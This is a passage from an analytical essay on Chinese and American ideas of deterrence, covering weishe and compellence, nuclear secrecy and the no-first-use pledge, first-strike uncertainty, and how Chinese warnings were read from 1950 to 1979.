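A better argument for similarity comes from American practice. In 2015 the US Department of Defense said that it wanted to "deter conflict and coercion" in Asian waters, an aim broad enough to cover nearly anything. Blasko points out that Washington regards its own operations in the South and East China Seas as deterrent, but not China's. Jiang (2024), a Chinese scholar, finds in *The Shift of Contemporary American Deterrence Theory* that Americans have stretched the concept too far by applying it to space, computer networks and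 "integrated" deterrence. American analysts make much the same complaint about *weishe*.

American and Chinese writers are also supposed to differ on whether using force can count as deterrence. Cheng (2016), in *Prospects for Extended Deterrence in Space and Cyber*, says that Chinese writers treat the actual use of space weapons as the highest level of deterrence, whereas Americans rarely count the use of weapons as deterrence at all. An article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, takes the strict American view that a state that has to use force has, by definition, failed to deter. Schelling disagreed, and described an "active" deterrence in which a defender who cannot stop an invasion resists anyway, so that mounting losses persuade the invader to give up. His examples include the fifteenth-century Swiss, whose way of losing battles discouraged others from fighting them.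 This is narrower than the Chinese idea, because the defender is responding to an attack, but it also uses fighting to send a message.

Both sides have also been criticized for neglecting assurances. Sundquist reports that Taylor Fravel, an American specialist on the Chinese military, found little about assurances in recent Chinese articles on deterrence. Schelling had made the same criticism of Western governments.

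The two sides differ more clearly in how confident they are of controlling events. According to Sundquist, Chinese strategy texts are written on the assumption that escalating in careful steps will produce the desired result, and they contain little about accidents. One manual for China's missile forces proposes firing an intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead at an adversary's homeland to signal resolve. The adversary's officers tracking the missile could not know what it carried and might well treat it as a nuclear attack. American and Chinese planners could disagree about whether such a launch was sensible even if they agreed on every definition.

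### Why the gap exists

The four current explanations are language, strategic culture, China's past weakness and self-interest. They predict different things, so evidence could in principle distinguish between them.

Writers in Taiwan can distinguish deterrence from compellence in Chinese, so the language itself is not responsible for the trouble in telling them apart. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, in its *Bilingual Glossary*, translates "deterrence" as *hezu* (嚇阻), roughly "frighten and block", rather than *weishe*. *China's Strategical Thinking of Deterrence Theory* (Liu 2020), a Taiwanese doctoral student's study of China's 1979 war with Vietnam, uses *weishe* for Beijing's whole concept and *hezu* for the "pure" kind that does without combat. Taiwanese scholars also have a separate word for compellence, *weibi* (威逼).

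The test is imperfect because Taiwan's armed forces have close ties to the American military and may have adopted its categories. Having two words also doesn't solve Li's problem. *嚇阻在灰色地帶衝突的適用性*, a 2022 Taiwanese article on deterrence and "grey-zone" pressure (pressure kept below the level of open fighting), encounters the same problem. Once an attack has changed the status quo, it is debatable whether the defender is still deterring or has begun to compel. Grey-zone pressure changes the status quo in many small steps, so the question arises repeatedly.

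In *Beyond Deterrence and Compellence*, a doctoral thesis from Taipei, Yu (2023) doubts that either term fully captures Beijing's military threats against Taiwan. Yu suggests that a state may also act out of fear of others' intentions, which it cannot know. If so, some Chinese exercises carry no demand, and an analyst who sorts them into deterrence or compellence will misread them.

Li favours the cultural explanation, tracing the broad meaning of *weishe* to a Chinese philosophy of holism. It would have to explain why some mainland authors use the word in the narrow American sense, and why Schelling reached similar conclusions about war without Chinese philosophy. The best test would be whether Chinese scholars take the same long view of China's own threats, asking what China did before a crisis as readily as what the United States did. Fravel found that the Chinese articles showed little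 awareness of how China's build-up alarms its neighbours. The PLA National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* (2020) divides *weishe* into offensive and defensive kinds, but classes China's own as defensive.

China's weakness may explain why its officials disliked the word *weishe*, but not why the word is so broad. A country that is threatened and cannot threaten back has reason to see deterrence as bullying. Its attitude should then soften as it grows stronger, and China's has. *Shield, sword, or symbol* (Wuthnow 2024) notes that the national five-year plan of March 2021 called on the PLA to build a "high-level strategic deterrent", using *weishe* approvingly for China's own forces. But the word's meaning has not narrowed, since the 2020 textbook still uses it to cover both preventing and forcing.

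A similar test applies to China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Sundquist suggests two possible reasons for the promise: China could not compete with the superpowers in nuclear brinkmanship, and threatening first use would have contradicted the Party's image of itself as an opponent of imperialist bullies. If weakness was the main reason, support for the promise should fade as the arsenal grows. Most Chinese writers still supported it up to 2023, which favours the ideological reason, though the build-up had begun only a few years earlier.

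The remaining explanation is self-interest. A government that likes existing arrangements gains from a distinction that makes threats to preserve them respectable, while a government that wants to change them gains from blurring that distinction. Schelling came close to admitting this about his own country when he wrote that he thought English lacked a word for compellence partly because the United States saw itself as an "unaggressive nation" that aimed to contain its rivals, not push them back.

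Cases with the roles reversed would test this. China has built military facilities on reefs in the South China Sea and now wants to keep them. If Chinese writers began to insist that threats made to protect those reefs were purely preventive, while American writers stressed how China had acquired them, interest would look like the main cause. Nobody seems to have made this comparison systematically. On present evidence, language is the weakest of the four explanations, and interest probably matters more than either side's theorists acknowledge.

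### A Chinese theory of deterrence

Some Chinese strategists want Chinese deterrence theory to differ more from American theory. In a Chinese-language paper from September 2024, reported by The Star, Jiang called for an "independent knowledge system" of deterrence. He argues that Chinese strategists imported mutual assured destruction from the American–Soviet arms race and took it for granted, although technology and game theory have since advanced. Wang Hongzhang, of the PLA Rocket Force Command College, wrote in 2012 that Western theories could not solve the problems of China's nuclear strategy.

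Jiang's first step is to understand current American theory accurately, and the resulting doctrines should be "understandable to the international community". Other countries could learn from a published framework what China would do in given circumstances, and why a country that has kept a low profile as a nuclear power is building so many more weapons. In *What is nuclear order?*, written for the American *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang (2026) looks for ways Washington and Beijing could cooperate on strategic stability.

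The proposal also suits the political climate. The introduction to Ren's *A Chinese Theory of International Relations, on China’s Own Terms* explains that building an "autonomous knowledge system" is one of Xi Jinping's major initiatives for the social sciences, so a scholar has career reasons to find Western theory inadequate. Jiang may still be right, but a call to build a Chinese theory is weak evidence that China already has one. Jiang says that deterrence theory came to China from the West in the 1980s, has developed little there since, and remains a "very niche" subject.

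Such a theory would help foreigners if Chinese strategists used it to state which existing arrangements China regards as settled, rather than only to introduce new vocabulary. Foreigners need that statement because *weishe* covers both protecting an arrangement and overturning one.

### Disputed baselines

Whether a threat deters or compels depends on the baseline, the state of affairs that counts as normal. A threat deters if complying with it leaves the baseline in place, and compels if complying means accepting a change to it. Two governments with different baselines can therefore classify the same threat differently while both using the words correctly.

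Taiwan is the most dangerous example. Cheng notes that Beijing sees Taiwan, the South China Sea and the Japanese-controlled Senkaku Islands as matters of Chinese territorial sovereignty. It arguably regards pressure over them as defensive, because it defines the status quo as China's territorial integrity. The United States defines the status quo by who governs these places now. When Beijing threatens force to prevent "secession", it is deterring by its own definition of the status quo, while Taipei feels pressed towards a union it has never accepted.

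PLA doctrine makes the starting point still harder to fix. The 2005 *Science of Military Strategy*, as Blasko quotes it in War on the Rocks, distinguishes "the first shot" in politics from the first shot in tactics. If another country violates China's sovereignty politically, China may fire first militarily and still consider itself to be responding. Blasko recognizes that this quickly turns into a dispute over whose earlier move justified whose response. Americans have similar disputes, and the two governments could easily have one over AI.

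The choice of baseline can also affect whether a threat works, because people usually fight harder for what they think is theirs. In the earlier island example, a state valued a disputed island at 40 units and faced an even chance of losing 100 as punishment. The expected loss of 50 was enough to deter it. Now suppose the state believes that its rival stole the island, and so values getting it back at 60. The rival, which considers the island its own, assumes that the state is merely greedy and still values it at 40, so it expects the same threat to work. The state understands the threat and believes it as much as before, but attacks because it now values the island at more than the expected loss.

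## Transparency and opacity as sources of strength

American and Chinese strategists also disagree about how much a state should reveal to make its threats work. A state can be open about its intentions, meaning what it would do with its forces, or about its capabilities, meaning how many weapons it has and how good they are. Under arms control treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026, the United States gave Moscow the numbers and map coordinates of its missile silos. But it keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and describes only loosely when it might do so. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first but does not publish how many it has. Officials on each side complain that the other hides the more important information.

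### The American case for showing strength

American analysts usually judge a foreign threat by the rival's capability and intent, and they rely more on capability. Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing, in a chapter of the volume by Li and Zhao, quotes Brendan Mulvaney's explanation that armed forces are hard to transform in a short time, while "intentions or policy can change very quickly" and may be deceptive. A country that shows its forces therefore gives its rival reliable evidence. In the inequality used earlier, visible weapons establish *C*, the cost of punishment, and leave only *p*, the chance of punishment, uncertain.

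The United States also has allies to convince. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) quotes former British defence secretary Denis Healey's estimate that American retaliation needed 5 per cent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. If Healey was right, a country that protects others has to display far more strength than deterrence alone requires.

In the American view, secrecy also makes rivals assume the worst. Around 2011 Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, argued that China had thousands of nuclear warheads, not hundreds. Wu responded by calculating how many warheads China could build from its estimated 1.8 tons of weapon-grade plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads at 4 kilograms each, and the uranium for 640 at 25 kilograms each. Allowing for a large reserve of material,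 Wu put the arsenal at 200 to 300. Outsiders could thus work out a ceiling without Beijing's help, though that ceiling now looks less reliable. In *China’s Nuclear Buildup* (2026), Hui Zhang, a nuclear researcher at Harvard, puts the current arsenal at about 620 warheads and considers nuclear material a weaker constraint than people often assume.

American officials have repeatedly complained about China's secrecy. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a February 2026 speech in which Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that China was expanding its arsenal without "any indication of China's intent or endpoint". *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Emma Cheng, 2025), a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, finds that this uncertainty has led some officials to assume that China has dropped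 its no-first-use promise and wants as many weapons as the United States. Cheng considers both outcomes possible but not the most likely.

Secrecy can also lead a rival to underestimate a country's forces. In 2020, the US Department of Defense forecast that China's stockpile of nuclear warheads might double by 2030. That forecast was out of date by 2024, when the department's estimate reached 600 warheads. An American planner who trusted the forecast would have prepared for a much smaller force than the one China was building.

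### The Chinese case for hiding weakness

A research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies argued in Beijing Review in 2012 that a strong country frightens its rivals by showing its forces, while a weak one reveals how little it has and becomes easier to attack. Demanding equal openness from both therefore favours the strong.

The essayist illustrates this with the "empty fortress", a story from the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. The strategist Zhuge Liang, caught in a city with hardly any troops, opens the gates and sits on the wall playing a zither. The enemy general suspects an ambush and withdraws. The story fits the argument less well than the essayist suggests, because Zhuge Liang puts on a display. The display works because the enemy knows he is cautious and because nobody outside can see over the wall, whereas a modern state would have to deceive satellites.

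Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, distinguishes transparency in doctrine from transparency in numbers in the ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). Fu calls China the most transparent nuclear state in doctrine because its no-first-use promise is unconditional. On numbers, Fu defends "a certain degree of ambiguity", citing the much larger American arsenal, American missile defences, planned American missiles near China and the American refusal to make the same promise. For these reasons, Fu says, nobody can expect China to be open about both doctrine and numbers.

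Fu would not even say whether China had more warheads than Britain or France. But when the interviewer raised an American envoy's claim that China might already have 1,000, Fu cited the Pentagon's figure in the low 200s and hoped the envoy had read the report. By citing an American estimate, Fu could suggest that the arsenal was small without confirming its size.

The Chinese government's publications reflect the same priorities. In a chapter in Li and Zhao, Wu finds that they mainly convey intentions, then the history of the nuclear programme, then existing forces, and barely mention future plans. Most Chinese scholars think that trust has to come before openness about weapons. They point out that the United States worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones. Western negotiators prefer to start with small practical checks and let trust build up. Wu argues that waiting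 for trust can mean waiting forever, and that practical checks may leave the underlying quarrel unaddressed.

Two other Chinese scholars, Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, are more suspicious. They argue that Washington gains most when a rival refuses its demands for openness, because the refusal discredits the rival and gives Washington an excuse for tougher measures. A Chinese official who believed this would see Yeaw's speech as part of a campaign, however it was worded.

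### First-strike uncertainty

The military reasoning behind Chinese secrecy is easiest to follow in Wu's 2013 article, which asks how a small nuclear force can deter an enemy capable of destroying most of it. The usual Cold War answer was "assured retaliation", in which some weapons are certain to survive even a surprise attack and strike back. Wu lists four ways to achieve it:

- building a very large number of weapons
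- keeping quiet submarines at sea at all times
- keeping silo missiles ready to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads land
- moving mobile missiles around constantly and at random

China could do none of these in 2013. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and in peacetime it kept its missiles off alert, mostly without their warheads.

Wu thinks China relied instead on "first-strike uncertainty", a term from the political scientist Devin Hagerty's work on India and Pakistan. It is the chance that a country striking first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. The attacker doesn't know exactly how many weapons the defender has or where they are, so it can't be confident of destroying them all. Since a single surviving weapon could destroy a city, the attacker holds back. The defender can't be sure that any of its weapons would survive, so it also has reason to be cautious.

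Suppose an attacker has found 25 missiles and aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target, so a missile escapes both with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The chance of destroying all 25 is

0.9975²⁵ ≈ 0.94

which leaves a 6 per cent chance of retaliation. Now suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the defender has at least one more missile somewhere. Its chance of complete success falls to 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47, and the chance of retaliation rises to 53 per cent.

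If disarming the defender is worth 100 units to the attacker and retaliation would do it 1,000 units of harm, the attacker expects to gain from a strike only when the chance of retaliation is below 10 per cent. In this example, doubt about one missile is enough to prevent a war. The table shows how a public statement by the defender would change the result if the attacker believed it.

| What the defender publishes | Chance of retaliation | Expected loss | Does a strike pay? |
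|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% | 530 | No |
| "Fewer than 50 missiles" | About 53% | About 530 | No |
| "Exactly 25 missiles" | 6% | About 60 | Yes |
| "Exactly 30 missiles" | Close to 100% | About 1,000 | No |

Publishing an exact missile count weakens a country's deterrent if the attacker has already found every missile, and strengthens it if the attacker has missed some. The defender usually can't tell which is true because it doesn't know what the other side's satellites and spies have found, so silence is safer. Even a truthful claim of 30 missiles might not help, since a country with 25 would have good reason to make the same claim. Inspectors could confirm the number, but only by learning where the missiles are.

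Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao separates harmful from harmless disclosures in much the same way. Knowing the arsenal's exact size, its storage sites, or the missiles' accuracy and guidance systems would help an enemy plan a disarming strike, but knowing only the arsenal's rough size would not. News of flight tests may even strengthen deterrence by showing that the missiles work.

Wu finds that surprisingly little uncertainty was enough for deterrence, but declines to give a percentage. In the mid-1970s China had about 25 DF-3 missiles, which travelled with a long train of service trucks and needed four hours to prepare for launch. American and Soviet leaders already believed that some would survive an attack. Chinese leaders lacked that confidence until the mid-1980s, when their missile troops could launch without outside technicians. This is good evidence about what each side believed, but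 weaker evidence that the missiles deterred anyone, since Wu can't show that either superpower would otherwise have attacked in those years.

Better American technology threatens this kind of deterrent. A missile defence that stopped nine out of ten lone survivors would cut the 53 per cent in the example to about 5, and the strike would again be worth the risk. Better surveillance would also help an attacker. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition flew 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that they destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against drawing comfort from this, because the United States watches China's missiles far more closely than it watched Iraq's. The logic of concealment also applies to AI projects. A rival planning sabotage would have to worry that it had missed a data centre, so a government that expected sabotage would have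 a reason to hide some of its computing power.

### No first use as openness about intentions

Chinese officials answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to China's no-first-use pledge. If China will fire nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack, a country that plans no such attack has little reason to care how many China owns. The essayist in Beijing Review says outright that the pledge makes such questions "of little importance". Jiang presents the pledge as a sign of China's self-restraint.

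A government that intends to break a no-first-use promise can make it as easily, and in the same words, as one that intends to keep it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Stability* recounts the precedent American experts have in mind. The Soviet Union repeatedly made the same promise, but after the Cold War the Americans learned that Soviet war plans had included using nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. In 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said he could drive a truck through China's no-first-use policy.

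Some Chinese military texts add to the doubts. A witness in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review* (2021) points to authoritative works that envisage threatening nuclear use if an enemy attacks major Chinese cities with conventional weapons. The best-known is a 2004 manual for China's missile forces, which discusses lowering the "nuclear deterrence threshold". Wu thinks American readers have misunderstood it. The passage describes measures such as announcing which targets China would hit, and Wu agrees with Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on China's nuclear policy, that these show readiness to retaliate. An enemy fighting a conventional war might still take such an announcement as a threat to use nuclear weapons first.

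Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, reports that American strategists tend to expect China, like any nuclear power, to use nuclear threats when that serves its security. They therefore expect Beijing to threaten escalation if it is losing a conventional war, whatever its policy says. If this expectation rests on an assumption about nuclear powers in general, a clearer Chinese promise will do little to change it.

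The Pacific Forum (2025) argues that if all nuclear powers gave up first use, countries with stronger conventional forces might feel free to attack. This objection would remain even if everyone believed China, because the interests of states that rely on the threat of first use conflict with those of states that don't. The Pacific Forum also calls China's proposal for a general no-first-use agreement a way to distract from its nuclear build-up and avoid transparency. That charge is about China's honesty, and evidence could in principle settle it.

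China's handling of its weapons is better evidence of its intentions than its words. It has traditionally stored most warheads away from the missiles, which would make a surprise attack harder. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China’s New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?*, written before the last US–Russian treaty expired, counted only 24 deployed Chinese warheads. Emma Cheng concludes that China still appears to follow no-first-use in both doctrine and operations, but that its leaders would probably consider abandoning it if their survival were threatened.

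The physical evidence for China's no-first-use promise is becoming less clear. In October 2019 Fu Cong called on all nuclear states to stop preparing to launch on warning. *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack* (Kulacki, 2019) describes this appeal as unprecedented from a Chinese official. Six years later Emma Cheng judged that China was probably adopting such a posture itself. Launching on warning is compatible with no-first-use, since the enemy has already fired. But a missile that must launch within minutes needs its warhead mounted in peacetime, so foreign observers would lose one of the few physical signs that supported the promise.

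### Culture or weakness?

The Beijing Review essayist traces Chinese reticence to Confucian moderation, Taoist humility, Sun Tzu's teaching that warfare is based on deception, and Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile. The essayist concludes that China can't fully accept Western standards of military openness.

China's conduct doesn't fit this well. It showed its strategic missiles in public at the 1984 National Day parade and unveiled new ones in 1999, 2009 and 2015. In January 2011 its J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight, with reporters watching, a few hours before the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, met President Hu Jintao. Gates took it as a personal insult. Wu recounts in Li and Zhao that in the 1980s and 1990s China let American scientists visit almost all of its nuclear weapons laboratories and its test sites, although it knew that some were intelligence officers.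 The visits ended after a US congressional report accused China in 1999 of stealing warhead designs. China's relations with Washington had changed by then, without any change in Chinese philosophy.

American openness also depends on circumstances. During negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States pressed for on-site inspections and China wanted to limit them. Once the text was final, the US Senate attached its own limits on inspections, while Chinese officials and companies welcomed the inspectors. Neither country publishes the sound signatures of its submarines or the signal characteristics of its radars.

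Weakness explains the Chinese pattern better than culture does. A parade proves that a missile exists without revealing how many there are or where the army keeps them, so an attacker can't be sure that a first strike would destroy them all. But weakness doesn't explain why, for years, no map showed the headquarters of China's missile force, even though a series of senior American visitors had been there. Nor does it explain why a Chinese destroyer welcomed the Russian public aboard in 2007 and the Chinese public only in 2010. Wu blames old habits and a closed political system in which no agency gains by releasing information.

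A government may sometimes seem opaque because it has not yet made a decision. China mastered the neutron bomb in the 1980s but never deployed it. When foreigners asked what it was for, Chinese officials had no clear answer because, Wu says, the government had not yet decided whether to deploy it. An American used to programmes with a stated purpose could easily have mistaken this indecision for concealment.

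### What the nuclear build-up has changed

If China kept quiet because it was weak, it should become more open as it grows stronger. Li Bin made roughly this forecast, according to Wu's chapter. As Chinese missiles became better at surviving an attack, China would rely on hiding their locations and would no longer need to hide how many it had. Commercial satellites would make some kinds of concealment pointless anyway.

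China's nuclear build-up offers a test. Zhang gives figures of about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 now, along with some 320 new silos for intercontinental missiles in three desert fields. The 620 comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whose findings Choi (2026) reported in June in *China’s nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600, with more in production.

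A force of this size needs less secrecy. An attacker that knew the position of all 320 silos and aimed two warheads at each would use 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that the last US–Russian treaty let each side deploy. With the same 95 per cent accuracy as before, its chance of destroying every silo would be 0.9975³²⁰, or about 45 per cent. That leaves about a 55 per cent chance of retaliation, slightly better for China than in the earlier example, even with nothing hidden. Submarines and mobile launchers would raise it further. If some silos were empty, China would need to hide only which ones, since the attacker would have to target them all.

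China's nuclear forces have become more visible, but its official statements about them have not become more informative. At its September 2025 parade, China displayed nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air together for the first time. Its older silos were invisible on Google Earth when Wu wrote in 2013, but foreign researchers found the new fields in 2021. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) describes how the government at first declined to comment on these silos while state media dismissed them as windmills. Officials later denied any significant expansion. In a November 2025 white paper, China said it keeps its nuclear forces "at the minimum level required for national security". Fu used the same phrase in 2020, when the arsenal was less than half its present size.

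A defender of the weakness explanation could reply that it is too early to test it. China remains far behind the United States and Russia, and Zhang attributes the build-up mainly to fear that American weapons and missile defences could neutralise a small force. A country partway through such a build-up may have more reason than ever to keep quiet, because a rival might be tempted to act before the build-up is complete.

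Zhao doubts that American weapons are the main cause of China's nuclear expansion. China did not expand its arsenal much after Washington announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or after it left the treaty limiting such defences in 2002. Zhang can explain the restraint after 1983, when the United States was almost an ally. He explains 2002 less well, by arguing that Beijing came to see Washington as its main adversary only after 2011. Zhao also notes that if American weapons had been the main reason, Beijing would have gained by saying so and putting pressure on Washington. This is the hardest point for the weakness explanation to answer, because denying the silos gave no protection once anyone could see them from space.

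Zhao puts more weight on politics inside China. Xi Jinping has centralised decisions, removed earlier limits on the military's nuclear programme and pushed the traditional nuclear experts aside. Many of those experts did not foresee the build-up and still do not understand its military purpose. If domestic politics is why China says so little, a larger arsenal will not make it more open.

The build-up has also damaged China's claim to be open about its intentions. The Beijing Review essayist wrote in 2012 that China would "not devote significant financial resources to enlarging its nuclear arsenal". In October 2020 Fu said that China could afford a larger force but had made a "strategic choice not to pursue that path". According to Zhang, the leadership had already settled the scale of the new force in 2015 and 2016. Fu may have been sincere, since diplomats don't necessarily know what the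 military is planning, but that would do little to help a foreign government decide which Chinese statements to believe.

A government can enlarge its arsenal and still intend never to fire first, so none of this shows that the no-first-use promise is false. But it gives American officials a recent example of a stated intention that was a poor guide to what China built, and they may remember it when Beijing describes the purpose of an AI project.

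In 2016 Wu recommended that China publish an upper limit of 300 or perhaps 500 warheads for its arsenal. China has since passed both figures, and a government that expected to pass them had good reason not to publish either. If Beijing still refuses to give even a rough total once the silos are full and growth has slowed, it will be hard to accept military weakness as the main reason.

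## Chinese warnings and how they were read, 1950 to 1979

China warned the United States before fighting it in Korea in 1950, India before their 1962 war, and Vietnam before their 1979 war. From 1965 to 1968 it also warned the United States against widening the Vietnam War, and American ground forces never invaded the North. These cases can be compared by what Beijing said, what it meant, what the other government understood, and what explains any gap.

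### The warning hierarchy

Chinese officials rarely open a dispute with their strongest language. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study for the US National Defense University, describes a hierarchy of statements whose weight depends on who speaks, what kind of statement it is and where it appears. Beijing moves up the hierarchy if the other side persists. The table shows the hierarchy used since Mao's death in 1976.

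| Level | Leaders | Official protests | *People's Daily* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Party general secretary, president or premier | Statement by the Chinese government | Editorial (社论) |
| Second | Politburo member or vice premier | Foreign Ministry statement | Commentator article (本报评论员文章) |
| Third | Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Foreign Ministry spokesman's statement | Observer article (观察家) |
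| Lowest | Provincial governor or party chief | Comment at a Foreign Ministry press briefing | Other semi-official commentary, such as a "special commentator" (特约评论员) |

*People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee. Its editorials and commentator articles carry the leadership's authority, but a signed article on the same page does not, however angry its tone.

The wording also follows a rough order, from hints to open threats. These are some of the set phrases in that order, with the usual Chinese wording.

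| English | Chinese | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Playing with fire" | 玩火 (*wanhuo*) | *People's Daily* on Taiwan's politics, 1991 |
| China "cannot stand idly by" | 不能坐视不顾 (*bu neng zuoshi bu gu*) | Zhou Enlai on Korea, 1950 |
| Our forbearance has limits | 忍耐是有限度的 (*rennai shi you xiandu de*) | *People's Daily* on Vietnam, 1978 |
| Don't say we didn't warn you | 勿谓言之不预 (*wu wei yan zhi bu yu*) | The same editorial |
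| If attacked, we will certainly counterattack | 人若犯我，我必犯人 (*ren ruo fan wo, wo bi fan ren*) | The same editorial |

Godwin and Miller advise analysts to give more weight to the source than to the phrase, because minor commentators use many of the same expressions. "Stand idly by" is in the lower half of their list, but China's premier used it in 1950. The formats also change. In the 1960s *People's Daily* ran observer articles where it later ran commentator articles, so a foreign reader who had learned the system in one decade could misjudge it in the next.

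American governments use a similar sequence of warnings, from "no option has been taken off the table" to "the military option is on the table". American officials should therefore be familiar with graded warnings, even if they do not know the Chinese steps.

Chinese warnings are meant to deter, but they are also meant to justify the use of force to the Chinese public and to other countries if deterrence fails. A foreign government can't always tell from the words whether Beijing still hopes to prevent a war or is preparing its case for one.

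### Vietnam in 1979 and India in 1962

China used the full hierarchy of warnings in the months before it attacked Vietnam. In late July 1978 officials in two Chinese border regions protested about frontier incidents, and a vice foreign minister took up the complaints in August and September. On 7 November the Foreign Ministry issued a "strong protest" that mentioned China's "restraint and forbearance". Three days later the *People's Daily* asked Hanoi in an editorial, "How far will you go?" In another editorial on 25 December, "Our Forbearance Is Limited", the paper told Hanoi not to complain later that it had not been warned. The government announced a "counterattack" on 17 February 1979, the day Chinese troops crossed the border.

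The editorials made a clear threat about the border, but China's main grievance was that Vietnam had allied itself with the Soviet Union and was fighting China's ally Cambodia. Godwin and Miller point out that the November editorial came immediately after the Soviet–Vietnamese treaty, and the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia. A Vietnamese official who took the editorials literally might have thought that calming the border would be enough.

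It probably would not have been. Godwin and Miller read the December editorial as a sign that Beijing had already decided to use force. They doubt that Beijing expected Vietnam to leave Cambodia, and think it wanted to teach Moscow a lesson as much as it wanted to teach Hanoi one. They cover only the Chinese side of the exchange, so their account leaves open what Hanoi understood.

The dispute with India also involved a larger issue. In 1961 India began moving army posts forward into territory that China claimed. Beijing protested for more than a year, and on 20 October 1962 Chinese troops attacked. Godwin and Miller think China's central concern was keeping control of Tibet, where the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had supported rebels. China's only military road to Tibet ran through the disputed area. After a month China declared a ceasefire and returned to its earlier positions,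 which suggests it did not want more land.

India had plenty of warning and kept its posts where they were. Godwin and Miller don't explain why, but China's demand was a form of compellence and was hard to meet because India would have had to pull back posts it had already set up.

In *Fighting for reputation* (2014), Sijin Cheng argues that Chinese leaders fought in Korea, against India and in the 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union partly to protect their reputation for resolve. If so, threatening force puts pressure on Beijing to use it, because if the other side ignores the threat and Beijing does nothing, Beijing loses credibility it would have kept by staying silent.

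### What Zhou told Panikkar

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By the end of September, American-led United Nations forces had driven the North's army back and were approaching the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas. Washington had no diplomatic relations with Beijing, so Chinese warnings had to reach it through the press or other governments.

Zhou Enlai, who was premier and foreign minister, used both. At a meeting in Beijing to mark the first anniversary of the People's Republic, he said that China would not stand idle if "imperialism" invaded its neighbour's territory. Newspapers abroad carried the speech, including Hong Kong's China Mail, in *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950). Then, on the night of 2–3 October, Zhou met the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar.

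The Wilson Center's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950) reproduces the Chinese record from an official collection of Zhou's papers. Zhou said that American troops were trying to cross the parallel and widen the war. If they did, he said, 我们不能坐视不顾，我们要管 (*women bu neng zuoshi bu gu, women yao guan*), "we cannot sit by and ignore it, we will *guan*." The verb *guan* (管) can mean to take charge of something, to deal with it or simply to concern oneself with it, and it does not specify military force.

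The warning was less vague by the time it reached Washington. According to Ovodenko's *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (2007), which is based on American archives, the State Department was told on 3 October that China would intervene if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. That is more explicit than the Chinese record, in which Zhou mentions American troops but never promises to tolerate South Korean ones. The published record may be incomplete, but if it is accurate, Panikkar or the officials who passed on his report made the warning clearer, so the translation of *guan* can't explain why Washington discounted it.

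Zhou was less clear about what would satisfy China. When Panikkar asked what he meant by wanting to keep the Korean conflict local, Zhou replied that there were two separate matters. If the Americans crossed the parallel, China would *guan*. China also wanted the fighting to stop at once, the foreign troops to withdraw, and the countries concerned to negotiate a settlement at the United Nations. The first was a deterrent threat. The second asked the Americans to leave a country they had just fought to defend, and Zhou did not say whether stopping at the parallel would be enough by itself.

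The warning also came very late. On 27 September President Truman had authorised General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, to enter North Korea, and South Korean troops had crossed into it on 1 October. Panikkar told Zhou that the Americans might follow within twelve hours, but that the Indian government would need eighteen hours after receiving his telegram to do anything useful. Zhou answered that this was the Americans' affair.

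### Why Washington discounted the warning

American officials disagreed about how seriously to take the message. The ambassador in Moscow called it a "ploy", and the consul general in Hong Kong thought the Chinese wanted to look like champions of Asian nationalism. U. Alexis Johnson, who worked on the region at the State Department, thought it was probably a bluff but proposed sending only South Korean troops north in case it was not. The department's Office of Chinese Affairs, under O. Edmund Clubb, wrote that the threat "cannot safely be regarded as a bluff". Ovodenko finds that even sceptics became more worried as the warnings accumulated, though not enough to change the policy.

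Many American officials distrusted the messenger. In a memo of 2 October, CIA analysts dismissed earlier warnings from India because they considered its government biased against American policy in Korea. Panikkar's own reports had also been mixed. Cohen's *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950*, an article published by the CIA, calls one that reached Washington on 21 September "surprisingly muted". Panikkar observed in that report that the Chinese knew American bombers could destroy their cities but were reluctant to prepare civil defences.

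But distrust of Panikkar can't be the whole explanation, because American officials also discounted warnings that did not depend on him. Zhou's anniversary speech was public. On 10 October, Washington learned that the Chinese Foreign Ministry had declared that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by", but CIA analysts still expected China to stay out.

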